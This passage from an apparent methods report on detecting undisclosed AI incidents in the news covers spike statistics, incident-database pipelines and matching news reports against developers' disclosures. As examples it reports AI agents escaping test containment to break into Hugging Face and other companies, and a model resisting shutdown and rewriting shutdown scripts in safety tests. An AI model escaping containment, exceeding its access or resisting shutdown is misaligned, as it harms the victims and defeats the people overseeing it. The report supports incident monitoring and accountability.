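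One remedy is to cap each past count at that day's alarm limit. If the detector records the 200 as 100, the new limit is about 136 with a seven-day baseline and 110 with a 28-day one. Another is to use the median instead of the mean, along with a measure of spread that a single extreme day hardly affects. Deleting every alarm day from the baseline is riskier. If a product launch permanently doubled the coverage, the baseline would never adjust to the new level, and the alarms might continue for months.

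### Rare terms

Some of the most useful terms hardly ever appear in the news, such as the name of a small company that an agent has broken into. For these, it is natural to look at how many times more often the term appears than usual. Let `n_t` be the number of articles of all kinds on day t. The count to expect if the term appears at its baseline rate is

`e_t = n_t × (matches on baseline days / all articles on baseline days)`

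and the smoothed ratio is

`ratio = (x_t + c) / (e_t + c)`

If `c` is zero, this is today's rate divided by the baseline rate. A larger `c` pulls the ratio towards 1 when both counts are small. The table uses a `c` of 5. Its first two rows are invented, and the other two come from GDELT's data for the day of the Notre-Dame fire.

| Term | Expected | Actual | Plain ratio | Smoothed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
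| Name of an obscure software library | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 1.4 |
| The example series on a busy day | 40 | 80 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Seine River | 9.3 | 586 | 63 | 41 |
| Steamfitters Local 449 | 0 | 93 | Infinite | 20 |

The plain ratio ranks two articles about a software library far above 40 extra articles about a major developer. Ratios for rare terms jump this much because even one article is a large increase over a rare term's average. A term that appears on average once in ten days will, by chance alone, appear at least once on about 9.5% of days, and each of those days will show at least a tenfold rise. Someone tracking 1,000 such terms would see about 95 of these rises a day.

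With its loosest settings, the GDELT Project's test returned 56,941 possible anomalies among place names for a single day. Stricter settings cut the list to three, partly by ignoring names with almost no history. All three were connected with the fire. Smoothing is less strict than ignoring such names, because it removes the library with two mentions but keeps a completely new name with 93. With a `c` of 5, a new name needs 20 articles to reach a ratio of 5.

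The z-score has the same difficulty. If a term did not appear during the baseline period, its standard deviation is zero, and the formula divides by it. Programs avoid this by setting a minimum standard deviation. Tokars and colleagues note that with a minimum of 0.2, a single case after a quiet week is five standard deviations above the mean and sets off an alarm. Raising the minimum to 1 increased detection on the military data from 43.9% to 70.8%, more than any other change, because having fewer trivial alarms allowed them to lower the threshold for everything else.

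Collier deleted all daily counts of one or two after finding that isolated reports were often reassurances or routine updates. This made detection of disease outbreaks more accurate. A detector for AI incidents that did the same would discard the first report of a breakout if it appeared only in a trade paper.

### Rises that last several days

The z-score treats each day separately. If an incident brings the count to 80 a day for a week, it never passes the limit of 100, even though seven such days in a row would be very unusual. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day:

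`S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + (x_t - m)/s - k)`

The sum `S_t` starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a chosen level, `h`. Subtracting the allowance `k` every day keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating, and the sum never falls below zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, each day with 80 articles adds 2 - 0.5 = 1.5. After three such days in a row, the sum has gone from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5, so the alarm goes off on the third day.

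A single day with 120 articles adds only 3.5 and raises no alarm under these settings, although the z-score would have flagged it. A detector can run both rules, though this will produce a few more false alarms. The detector should also reset the sum to zero after an alarm. Otherwise, one day with 200 articles would bring the sum to 7.5, and it would stay above 4 for the next six average days. *The early bird catches the term*, which looked for outbreaks of illness in Twitter posts, treated alarms on consecutive days as one alarm.

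The CDC's C3 rule is a compromise that adds up the excess over only three days. *FluBreaks* describes C3 and simpler related rules, such as C2, as variations on CUSUM. In Collier's test, C3 found 78% of the outbreak reports and C2 found 73%, but C3 also raised more alarms, 7.7 per 100 days compared with 6.0.

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, took a different approach. The model assumes that a topic is always in one of two states, ordinary or burst, and looks for the sequence of states that best explains the whole series. In the version for daily counts, the ordinary share of matching articles, `p_0`, is the total number of matches divided by the total number of articles. The burst share, `p_1`, is `b` times as large, with `b` often set to 2. Putting day t in state i has a cost:

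`cost_i(t) = -ln[ C(n_t, x_t) × p_i^(x_t) × (1 - p_i)^(n_t - x_t) ]`

`C(n_t, x_t)` is the number of ways to choose `x_t` articles from `n_t`, and `ln` is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets is the probability of the day's count in that state, so the cost is low when the state makes the count likely. Moving from the ordinary state to the burst state adds `γ ln T` to the cost, where `T` is the number of days in the series and `γ` is usually 1. Moving back adds nothing. The program finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. The added cost of entering a burst prevents the model from switching at every small rise and allows one burst to continue through a quiet day.

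Suppose the example series comes from 300,000 articles a day over a year, and `b` is 2. Putting a day in the burst state then lowers the total penalty by about 0.693 × x_t - 40, and entering the state adds 5.9. Two consecutive days with 62 articles each are just enough to count as a burst, while a single day needs 67.

A threshold of 67 articles makes a poor alarm, because about 10% of ordinary days reach it under the negative binomial model. Kleinberg's method assumes that each article matches independently of the rest, which is the same mistake as in the Poisson limit. With `b` at 4, a single day needs 91 articles to trigger the alarm, and about 2% of ordinary days reach that. Raising `γ` also reduces false alarms.

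The model is awkward to use for an alarm because the state it assigns to recent days can change as new counts arrive. It is more useful for working out afterwards when coverage of an event began and ended, and for ranking bursts by their total saving. *bursts* (Binder, 2022) is a free R implementation of the version for individually timed events, but daily counts need the version given above.

### How many alarms would be real

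A detector will normally track many series. Ten developers and 20 sets of failure words make 200. Suppose that each of them behaves like the example, that they are independent and that the limit is 100. In a year there are 200 × 365 = 73,000 daily counts to check, and 0.95% of them exceed the limit by chance, which makes 692 false alarms. Now suppose that ten undisclosed incidents reach the news during the year and the detector flags six of them. Precision, the share of alarms that are what was sought, is

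`6 / (6 + 692) = 0.86%`

For each incident it finds, the detector raises about 115 false alarms. A regulator might find this acceptable. If an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, a year's false alarms take 115 hours, or about 19 minutes a day, and each incident found requires 19 hours of reading. With the Poisson limit, there would be 12,113 false alarms a year, or 33 a day, and dismissing them would take about 2,000 hours, which is a full-time job.

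False alarms would come in clusters because real series rise together, though their average number would be the same as if the series were independent. On the day of a big product launch, dozens of series could exceed their limits at once, and an analyst with 40 alarms to read could easily miss the one unrelated to the launch. Real precision would also be lower than 0.86%, because the detector would flag incidents that the developer had already disclosed.

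Suppose each of the ten incidents adds 67 articles to one series on its busiest day, as the hospital break-in did in the earlier comparison of counting methods. The total exceeds the higher limit of 100 if that day's ordinary coverage is at least 34 articles. This happens on 57% of days, so the detector flags an average of 5.7 of the ten incidents, which gives the rounded figure of six.

| Limit | Ordinary days above it | False alarms a year | Incidents flagged, out of 10 | Precision |
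|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.97 (Poisson) | 16.6% | 12,113 | 10 | 0.08% |
| 80 | 4.0% | 2,943 | 9.5 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.95% | 692 | 5.7 | 0.8% |
| 120 | 0.20% | 147 | 2.2 | 1.5% |
| 150 | 0.017% | 12 | 0.3 | 2.6% |

Raising the limit from 100 to 120 removes almost four-fifths of the false alarms, but the detector then misses more than half of the incidents it would have found. Lowering the limit to 80 finds nearly four more incidents but adds about 600 false alarms for each one. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, that is 100 hours of work per additional incident.

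Precision stays below 3% at every limit in the table because incidents of this size are not much larger than the ordinary variation in coverage, and there are only ten of them among 73,000 daily counts. A backstop should probably use a fairly low limit and a low-effort way of sorting the alarms, such as having a language model read the articles first.

Published results for similar rules look much better than this. The five rules that Collier tested had a precision of 45% to 56% and found 72% to 80% of the outbreaks that experts had reported on ProMED-mail, a mailing list for disease alerts. But Collier had mostly chosen diseases and countries with known outbreaks, so the data had 4.4 expert reports per 100 days. The 200 series have 0.014 incidents per 100 days, about 300 times fewer.

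Collier's most precise rule, C2 with separate weekend baselines, raised no alarm on 97% of days without an outbreak. If it performed equally well on the 200 series, the other 3% would produce about 2,190 false alarms a year. If it also found seven of the ten incidents, its precision would be 0.3%. A reported precision of 50% for a news detector should therefore be read alongside how common the events were in the test.

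### The media-storm study

*Reap the Wild Wind* (Markus, Levi and colleagues, 2024) also tested spike detection, but on general news and with a different target. Its target was media storms, which are sudden, temporary surges of attention to one story or issue. The test used 1,187,607 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*, published between 1996 and 2016.

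They did not count articles that matched a query. Their idea was that on an ordinary day a newspaper covers many unrelated subjects, while in a storm a large share of its articles are about the same thing. A program turned each article into a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how widely the day's articles were spread out. A storm should make the spread unusually small. They measured it in four ways, using:

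- the people, places and organisations named in the article;
- its mixture of 100 topics, which software had identified from the articles themselves;
- three elements of plot, namely complication, resolution and success;
- a general representation of its meaning from a language model.

Prophet, a free forecasting program from Facebook, then predicted each of the four signals from its long-term trend, its weekly and yearly cycles and the dates of holidays. A day was anomalous on a signal if that signal fell outside the range Prophet predicted. A candidate period had to last at least two days and be anomalous on most of the four signals. An expert read the headlines from each candidate period, consulted lists of historical events and decided whether there had been a storm.

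The researchers began with 48 known storms from 1996 to 2006 and adjusted Prophet's settings to detect as many as possible without raising too many other alarms. They added the storms the expert confirmed, adjusted the settings again, and repeated this until the fourth round found only one new storm. For each year from 2007 to 2016, they used settings based on storms from earlier years. This is closer to real use, where a detector cannot be tuned to events that have not happened yet.

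Markus and colleagues found 221 storms in total. The expert rejected 28% of the candidates from the first period and 22% from the second, so precision was 72% and 78%. They also gave 320 candidates to GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and it rejected about 70% of the storms the expert had confirmed. The rejected storms included the 2010 BP oil spill and the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

These precision figures are far above the 0.86% in the example mainly because a media storm is itself a kind of spike, so software that finds a large and lasting convergence in the news has usually found a storm, whatever the cause. Undisclosed AI incidents are one rare cause among many. The 221 storms included Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which exposed something an organisation had kept secret. But 43 were about US elections, and others were about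 sporting events. One, in 2010, was about airport security and had no identifiable trigger.

The study gives little indication of how many storms the method missed, because the researchers had no complete list to compare against and did not check a sample of the days without alarms, though they suggest doing so in future. It also provides little evidence about smaller stories. The three newspapers together supplied about 155 articles a day, so four articles about a breakout would hardly change the spread. The researchers also smoothed each signal over seven days, which would reduce a live detector's lead time.

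A detector for AI incidents could also work without search terms. A sudden convergence in coverage among 200 trade publications on software security might reveal a story that no query had anticipated, including one in which nobody has named the developer. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

### Looking for the first article

The rules so far all need many articles, but first-story detection needs only one. It flags an article that is unlike anything published before, so it can in principle catch a report that only one trade paper runs.

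Wurzer and Qin (2020), in *How UMass-FSD Inadvertently Leverages Temporal Bias*, describe the most successful approach. A program represents each article by its words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in the article but rare elsewhere. It then compares the new article, `d`, with every earlier article, `d_i`, and finds the closest match:

`novelty(d) = 1 - max similarity(d, d_i)`

The similarity is 0 for articles with no words in common and 1 for articles that use the same words in the same proportions. In *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines*, Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues used a threshold of 0.21 for an early competition. Their system declared a new article a first story if its similarity to the closest earlier article was below that threshold.

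Allan and colleagues thought that many users would accept a system that missed fewer than 10% of first stories and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other articles. If a query returned 400 articles a day, this error rate would produce about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, close to the 692 from the 200 series. Their own system fell far short of this standard. They calculated that reaching it would take a 20-fold improvement in the technology for recognising articles on the same topic, and saw little reason to expect one.

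Two decades later, Wurzer and Qin were still improving on the same system, reducing its error score from 0.697 to 0.688 on a collection of 278,108 news articles. A program that never flagged anything would score 1. They also found that part of the system's earlier success was accidental. It failed to update some of its calculations for old articles, which made new articles look more similar to old topics than they should have. This stopped the system from mistaking the return of an old topic for a new event.

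Schanda, Sanderson and Clough, in *Examining New Event Detection*, found no statistically significant improvement when a program could flag any early article about an event instead of the very first. They used a standard collection of news from newspapers, agencies and broadcasters. Allowing an extra 30 minutes reduced the combined rate of misses and false alarms from 0.29 to 0.23, and allowing a week brought no further improvement. They suggest that later reports tend to use the same words as the first, so a program that misses the first will also miss the others.

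This is a particular problem for AI incidents. A report that an agent has escaped a test and broken into a company would share most of its vocabulary with coverage of the Hugging Face breach, so the program would probably classify it as more news about that breach. Giving extra weight to names would help, since the victim's name may be the only important new word.

Newer ways of representing text may do better. *Real-time News Story Identification* (Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues, 2025) combines several of them to assign articles to stories as soon as they appear online, looking particularly at the events, people and places involved. The paper tests the system on a month of Slovene news. In a system like this, an article that fits no existing story starts a new one, which amounts to a first-story alarm.

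First-story detection still cannot be run on all news, because hundreds of unrelated stories begin every day. It is better suited to a small set of specialist publications, or to the results of a query that does not name a developer. In both cases, the daily count may stay at zero or one for weeks, which leaves almost no data for a spike rule to use. Counting articles remains more reliable for widely covered developers, where several hundred articles a day repeat the same few stories.

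## Sorting alarms into candidate incidents

An alarm consists of a date and a query. An analyst then has to find out which articles raised the count and whether any of them describe a possible incident.

Suppose the example series, which averages 40 articles a day and has a limit of 100, reaches 130 one Tuesday. The analyst downloads the articles and groups them by event:

| Group | Articles | Newsrooms that wrote their own piece | Decision |
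|---|---|---|---|
| A developer launches a new model | 58 | 21 | Discard |
| A family sues over advice a chatbot gave in 2024 | 34 | 9 | Discard if the original event is already on file |
| Opinion pieces and general warnings | 19 | 19 | Discard, but follow up any unfamiliar example |
| Passing mentions | 15 | 14 | Discard |
| An unexplained automated intrusion shuts down a hospital's booking system | 4 | 2 | Keep |

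The launch set off the alarm, since the count would have been only 72 without it. An analyst who stopped reading after explaining the spike would miss the hospital story, which matches the query only because it mentions the Hugging Face breach as background. Finding it also took some luck, because the same four articles would have raised no alarm on a day with no launch.

### What to keep and what to write down

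The editors of the AI Incident Database have the most detailed public rules for this kind of sorting. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask five questions about each report:

- Is there a specific event?
- Is there an identifiable AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it?
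- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

These questions filter out forecasts, general criticism of a technology, routine outages, and stories that involve AI only incidentally, such as an ordinary data breach at an AI company.

Someone looking for undisclosed incidents should relax two of these questions. The guide normally excludes failures that stay inside testing and have no further consequences, but this method is meant to find cases such as an AI system acting without instruction during a test. The second question would also exclude the hospital story, because nobody has established that AI was involved. That story belongs on a list of unresolved cases that the analyst rechecks when new reports appear.

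Atherton and McGregor treat a later lawsuit as another report about the original event, so it doesn't get a new record. But a lawsuit is sometimes the first public account of what happened, so the analyst should search for the underlying event before discarding the coverage.

For each candidate incident, the analyst should record what happened, who was affected, which system was involved, who developed it and who was using it. According to the guide, the analyst should date the incident by the day of the event or, failing that, the day harm first occurred, and use the publication date only as a last resort. For a detector, the analyst should also record the date of the earliest article, because lead time is measured from that date.

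If no source names the developer, that field should stay empty. The guide warns editors against guessing from a system's style or from which company is most popular. A wrong guess would be worse here than in an archive, because the next step is to ask why that company has said nothing.

### The OECD monitor's five steps

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates most of this work. It doesn't wait for a spike. It classifies every cluster of AI news that it receives, so four articles about a hospital can get in on a day when nothing else happens. According to the OECD, the process has had five steps since November 2024:

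1. Retrieval. The monitor takes event clusters from Event Registry that have an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. Classification of events. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each cluster and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. Classification of articles. The same two models read the individual articles, and the most common label among them becomes the label of the event. If the models first called an event an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, the monitor drops the event.
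4. Added details. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as the country, the type of harm and who was affected. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, and the choice favours outlets that rank highly in their own countries.
5. Grouping. The monitor converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar embeddings. o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event gets its own entry.

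The explanations attached to recent entries mention two more categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", so the classification has probably changed since the OECD wrote this description.

Each step can lose or distort an incident. Retrieval depends on the AI tag, so a report of strange automated requests that never mentions AI would probably not reach the language models. The vote in the third step could label a real incident a hazard if two articles report it and five others use it to warn about the future. The OECD describes no step for removing syndicated copies, so each copy of an agency story may get its own vote.

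The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* writes each summary when it adds the entry, so the summary can leave out details that emerge later. In one entry, from 21 October 2026, the summary and the explanation for the label seem to come from different articles. The summary describes a former investigator in Georgia who used a licence-plate system to stalk an ex-wife, but the explanation discusses a tool for mapping surveillance cameras.

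### About 10 a day, or about 30

The monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. In one passage, the OECD puts the number that turn out to be incidents or hazards at around 10 a day, but in a note below, it gives an average of 30.

The public list suggests that the second is closer. It grew from about 18,579 entries, when the newest was from 22 October 2026, to about 19,461, when the newest was from 28 November. That is 882 more in 37 days, or about 24 a day. This rate is approximate because the OECD is also reclassifying older entries, which could change the total. The 30 might also count events before the monitor groups them, but the OECD doesn't explain the difference.

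Either way, the monitor removes about 97% to 99% of AI news events, leaving few enough for one person to read. But at 24 a day, there would still be about 8,700 entries a year. If these included all ten undisclosed incidents from the earlier example, an analyst would read about 870 entries for each incident.

### How one breach became ten entries

The monitor runs every day and processes events from one to four days earlier. It keeps adding articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that articles published after that are likely to become a separate event. Four days covers the peak of most stories, but coverage of a breakout can continue for weeks as investigators find more victims.

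At least ten entries from 2026 cover the Hugging Face breach, alone or with other events:

- 20 July: *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, which names no developer
- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, from the day OpenAI said that its models were responsible
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, which gives the dates of the attack as 11 to 13 July
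- 26 July: *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, which gives the date as 22 July
- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, which adds four more platforms
- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, which adds a customer of a cloud-computing company
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, about the company's wider investigation
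- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, about the agents' use of an internal message board
- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, which brings in Meta, Anthropic and an investigation by Alabama
- 27 August: *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, which combines the breach with news of a product feature

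The four-day window explains only some of these. The first two entries are a day apart and two others share a date, so the grouping step must have failed too. The first summary may have looked like a different event because the developer was missing. The date in the "Skynet Day" entry is wrong, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already announced the intrusion on 16 July.

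The 20 July entry is a real example of state (c), in which an event is in the news but nobody has named the developer. It doesn't prove that the monitor flagged the event before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Entries go online one to four days after the news they cover, so this one could have appeared at any time from 21 to 24 July.

### From 77 entries to three cases

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of duplication can distort a count. They wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States asked for support. They downloaded the OECD monitor's US entries about chatbots or generated content that involved death, physical injury or psychological harm, and looked for such cases.

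There were 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and composite entries, which describe a general pattern or combine several events, left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold, but the cleaned counts are too small to establish a trend.

The same question produced 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Both 2024 matches were individual suicides. The 2025 matches were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composites. The smaller database therefore had more individual cases than the larger one in both years, although the comparison is rough because the researchers selected entries from the two sources differently.

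Composites can also hide incidents. On 28 November 2026, the OECD's monitor added a single entry about AI-generated legal documents that had disrupted at least 25 UK court cases that year. Some of those cases might have no entry of their own, and an analyst who deleted every composite would miss them. It is better to remove composites from the count but still read them for individual events.

### Entries that record a warning

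Many of the monitor's hazards are not events in any useful sense. One entry from 28 November records a warning about AI-driven cyberattacks from Hong Kong's technology secretary, and its summary ends, "No specific AI-related incident has occurred yet." Another, from the day before, records a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs. The list from a week earlier includes Google's plan to launch satellites carrying AI chips in 2029, with the comment that no AI-related harm has occurred.

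The OECD's broad definition of a hazard allows some of this. Reading only the entries classed as incidents would exclude some of the most relevant ones. On the same day as the Hong Kong warning, the monitor also classed as a hazard a report that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model had resisted shutdown in up to 40% of some safety tests and had rewritten shutdown scripts. This entry is far more useful to someone tracking uninstructed actions during testing than most of the incidents around it.

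The labels are not consistent either. In October, AI systems found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. The monitor produced three entries about this in two days. It labeled two as incidents because websites had gone offline, and the third as a hazard because no breaches had been reported.

A better filter would check whether something happened, separately from whether it did any harm. It would reject the Hong Kong speech and keep the DeepSeek result. A language model could apply this test to the few groups of articles behind an alarm with very little compute, and an analyst could check a sample of the groups it rejected.

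### How the AI Incident Database decides

Human contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or search with language models.

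The editors prevent most duplicates by keeping reports and incidents separate. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing, while an incident is the editors' short account of an event. A new article about a known event becomes another report on the same incident, however late it appears. The Hugging Face breach, for example, has one incident record in the AI Incident Database, with 12 reports attached.

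Software helps analysts search for existing records. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson built a tool that suggests related incidents when someone pastes in a text. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar method in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. It ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the title and full text of a new report. Either could help an analyst with a backlog of alarms, since choosing from a short list is much quicker than searching thousands of records.

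The database's website also has an AI News Digest, an automated news feed. The digest can supply leads, but an article joins an incident record only after someone submits it and an editor accepts it. The digest is therefore closer to the first step of the OECD's process than to the finished monitor.

Human editing is slow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day. That is roughly a fifteenth of the OECD monitor's rate, though the monitor's total includes hazards and duplicates. Only 11 of the 148 were in the group most likely to include breakouts, which covers AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

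The delay in adding incidents to the database varies widely. The editors created the Hugging Face record on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, according to a note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026). But the same three months of additions include a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. While following up reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage and added a group of earlier incidents that media outside the country had largely ignored. A detector based on new entries would have raised an alarm about Kosovo because an editor had chosen to research it. Such research can also record local incidents that an automated search of major outlets would miss.

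### Speed, accuracy and the cost of merging

The OECD's design is suited to finding leads within a few days, and the AI Incident Database's design is suited to counting separate events. For a backstop, it makes sense for software to collect and group the articles and for a person to decide what counts as one event. That person should also open the sources to confirm the date and the developer, as Atherton and McGregor require when editors use AI tools.

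The software should compare each new group with every earlier candidate, not just those from the past four days, and give extra weight to the victims' names.

When it is unclear whether two groups describe the same event, it is safer to keep them apart, because a mistaken merger can conceal an incident that the developer has never acknowledged, while a duplicate wastes only a few minutes. The breach of the Modal Labs customer shows the risk. The OECD's monitor gave it a separate entry, apparently through a grouping failure. The AI Incident Database attached a report about it to the Hugging Face record, which lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed. That is tidier, but someone checking OpenAI's disclosures against the database victim by victim could easily overlook the customer.

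Atherton and McGregor allow a broad campaign and a smaller event within it to have separate records, provided that the smaller event has its own date, victim or consequences and the two records link to each other. This compromise would work well for breakouts, because an analyst could have one record for the whole escape and one for each company the agents entered.

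## Checking candidates against developers' disclosures

A candidate incident counts as undisclosed only after someone has looked for the developer's own account of it and found none. Searching the web each time a candidate appears is unreliable, because companies edit and delete pages, and a statement that is online today may not have been there when the news broke. A more reliable method is to collect disclosures continuously in a dated ledger and check each new candidate against it.

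### Keeping the ledger

The ledger should cover the places where developers admit to failures:

- their incident and security pages;
- system cards, which describe the tests and known risks of a new model;
- periodic safety reports;
- filings with securities regulators;
- notices that other regulators have published, such as vehicle recalls.

Each entry needs the publication date, the event date, the system involved, the recipient, exactly what the developer acknowledged, and a saved copy of the page.

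Suppose two newspapers report on 9 May that a developer's AI agent shut down a hospital's booking system on 3 May. By the end of July, the ledger has three entries for that developer:

| Published | Document | Recipient | What the developer acknowledged | Date of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | System card | Public | During a test, an agent connected to an outside server | April |
| 12 May | Security page | Public | An agent entered a hospital's booking system (no mention of a shutdown) | 3 May |
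| 24 July | Quarterly filing | Investors | AI agents could act in unintended ways | None |

### Matching a candidate to a disclosure

An entry counts as a disclosure of the candidate only if it concerns the same system, the same event and the same period. Here, only the security page meets all three conditions. The system card describes an event from April, and the quarterly filing describes a risk but reports no event.

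The system's name doesn't have to match exactly, because a developer may write "an internal research model" where reporters use the name of its chatbot. If another company was running the system, that company's statements belong in the file too, but they don't count as disclosure by the developer.

A disclosure should count as a match only if it describes the same victim and the same action as the candidate incident. A developer that admits its agents broke into one company has not disclosed a break-in at another, even if both happened during the same escape.

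The analyst should match entries by the period in which the event happened, because a developer may publish months later. An entry that gives no date or victim is only a possible match, and the analyst should ask the developer about it.

The check has four possible outcomes. The table assumes that the alarm went off on 9 May, and what the developer published differs in the first, second and fourth rows.

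| Outcome | In the hospital example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the news | A full account appears on 7 May | -2 days |
| Disclosed after the news | A full account appears on 12 May | 3 days |
| Disclosed in part | The 12 May account omits the shutdown | 3 days for the intrusion, not yet known for the shutdown |
| Not found | Nothing matches by the date of the search | Not yet known |

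When the article and the disclosure appear on the same day, the analyst should check whether the reporter was covering an announcement or had prompted one by asking for comment, as happened with the Gemini hacks. The lead time may be zero in both cases, but the press found something the developer had not volunteered only in the second.

The label "disclosed in part" does not mean that the developer is hiding the rest. If the newspapers are wrong about the shutdown, the security page is already complete.

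### Disclosures that outsiders cannot see

"Not found" means only that there was no match in the places searched on the date of the search. The developer may have told the hospital privately or reported the incident to a regulator in confidence. It may also still be investigating within the time the law allows.

Reports to California stay confidential. The state's anonymised summaries will be little help with matching because the public won't know which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). Reports to the EU's AI Office are also hard to check. Developers can comply with the AI Act by voluntarily following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced in part in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Under the Code, the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what developers send to the AI Office.

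The record should therefore state separately whether the developer disclosed the incident to the public, the affected party and each relevant regulator. For regulators, the answer will often be "unknown". Sometimes asking the regulator settles it, as when the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. A regulator that ran its own detector would have a big advantage, because it could compare the alarms with the confidential reports it had received.

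### A precedent in securities filings

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale comparison of incidents from the news with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings are public and dated, and companies can be liable for misleading statements in them, so they are a good record to check incidents against.

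The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, using three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then assigned one of 24 risk types to each incident and to each passage about an AI harm in the filings. The types included discrimination, security vulnerabilities and disinformation. The model's labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

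For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk beforehand, and whether it then named the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

| | Risk type disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed after | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed after | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

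Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type of risk that the company mentioned neither before nor after the incident. In the other half, the company mentioned the type of risk, but not necessarily the incident. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. The study counts this incident as covered, partly because Meta's annual report had warned of security vulnerabilities in its AI in January, before the incident happened. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%.

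Matching by risk type suits the researchers' question of whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred, since a warning written in advance can't describe a particular event. But it is far too loose for finding undisclosed incidents. When the researchers checked a sample of 94 covered incidents, a filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those matches relied on general sentences such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed."

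Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mostly report harms in filings when those harms threaten to cost them money.

The share of incidents with no matching risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that companies have become more open about their own failures, because many of them started to mention AI risks at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a risk type came within a year of their own incident of that type.

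In the study, the median gap between when the harm began and the date a database gave the incident was 117 days, among incidents where both dates were known. Using the database's date for every incident would have credited companies with 106 more advance warnings, some of which they had published after the harm began.

The study's main limitation for a detector is that it leaves out private companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any sampled company except Alphabet. The incidents also come from databases that depend on media coverage, so the study cannot show how often companies disclose events that never reach the news.

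### Four disclosures in 307 incidents

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used a matching method much closer to what a detector needs. For each incident, they checked whether the company mentioned the incident itself in its SEC filings over the following 12 months. Of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to 2026, they could connect 307 to a total of 21 US-listed companies.

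| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

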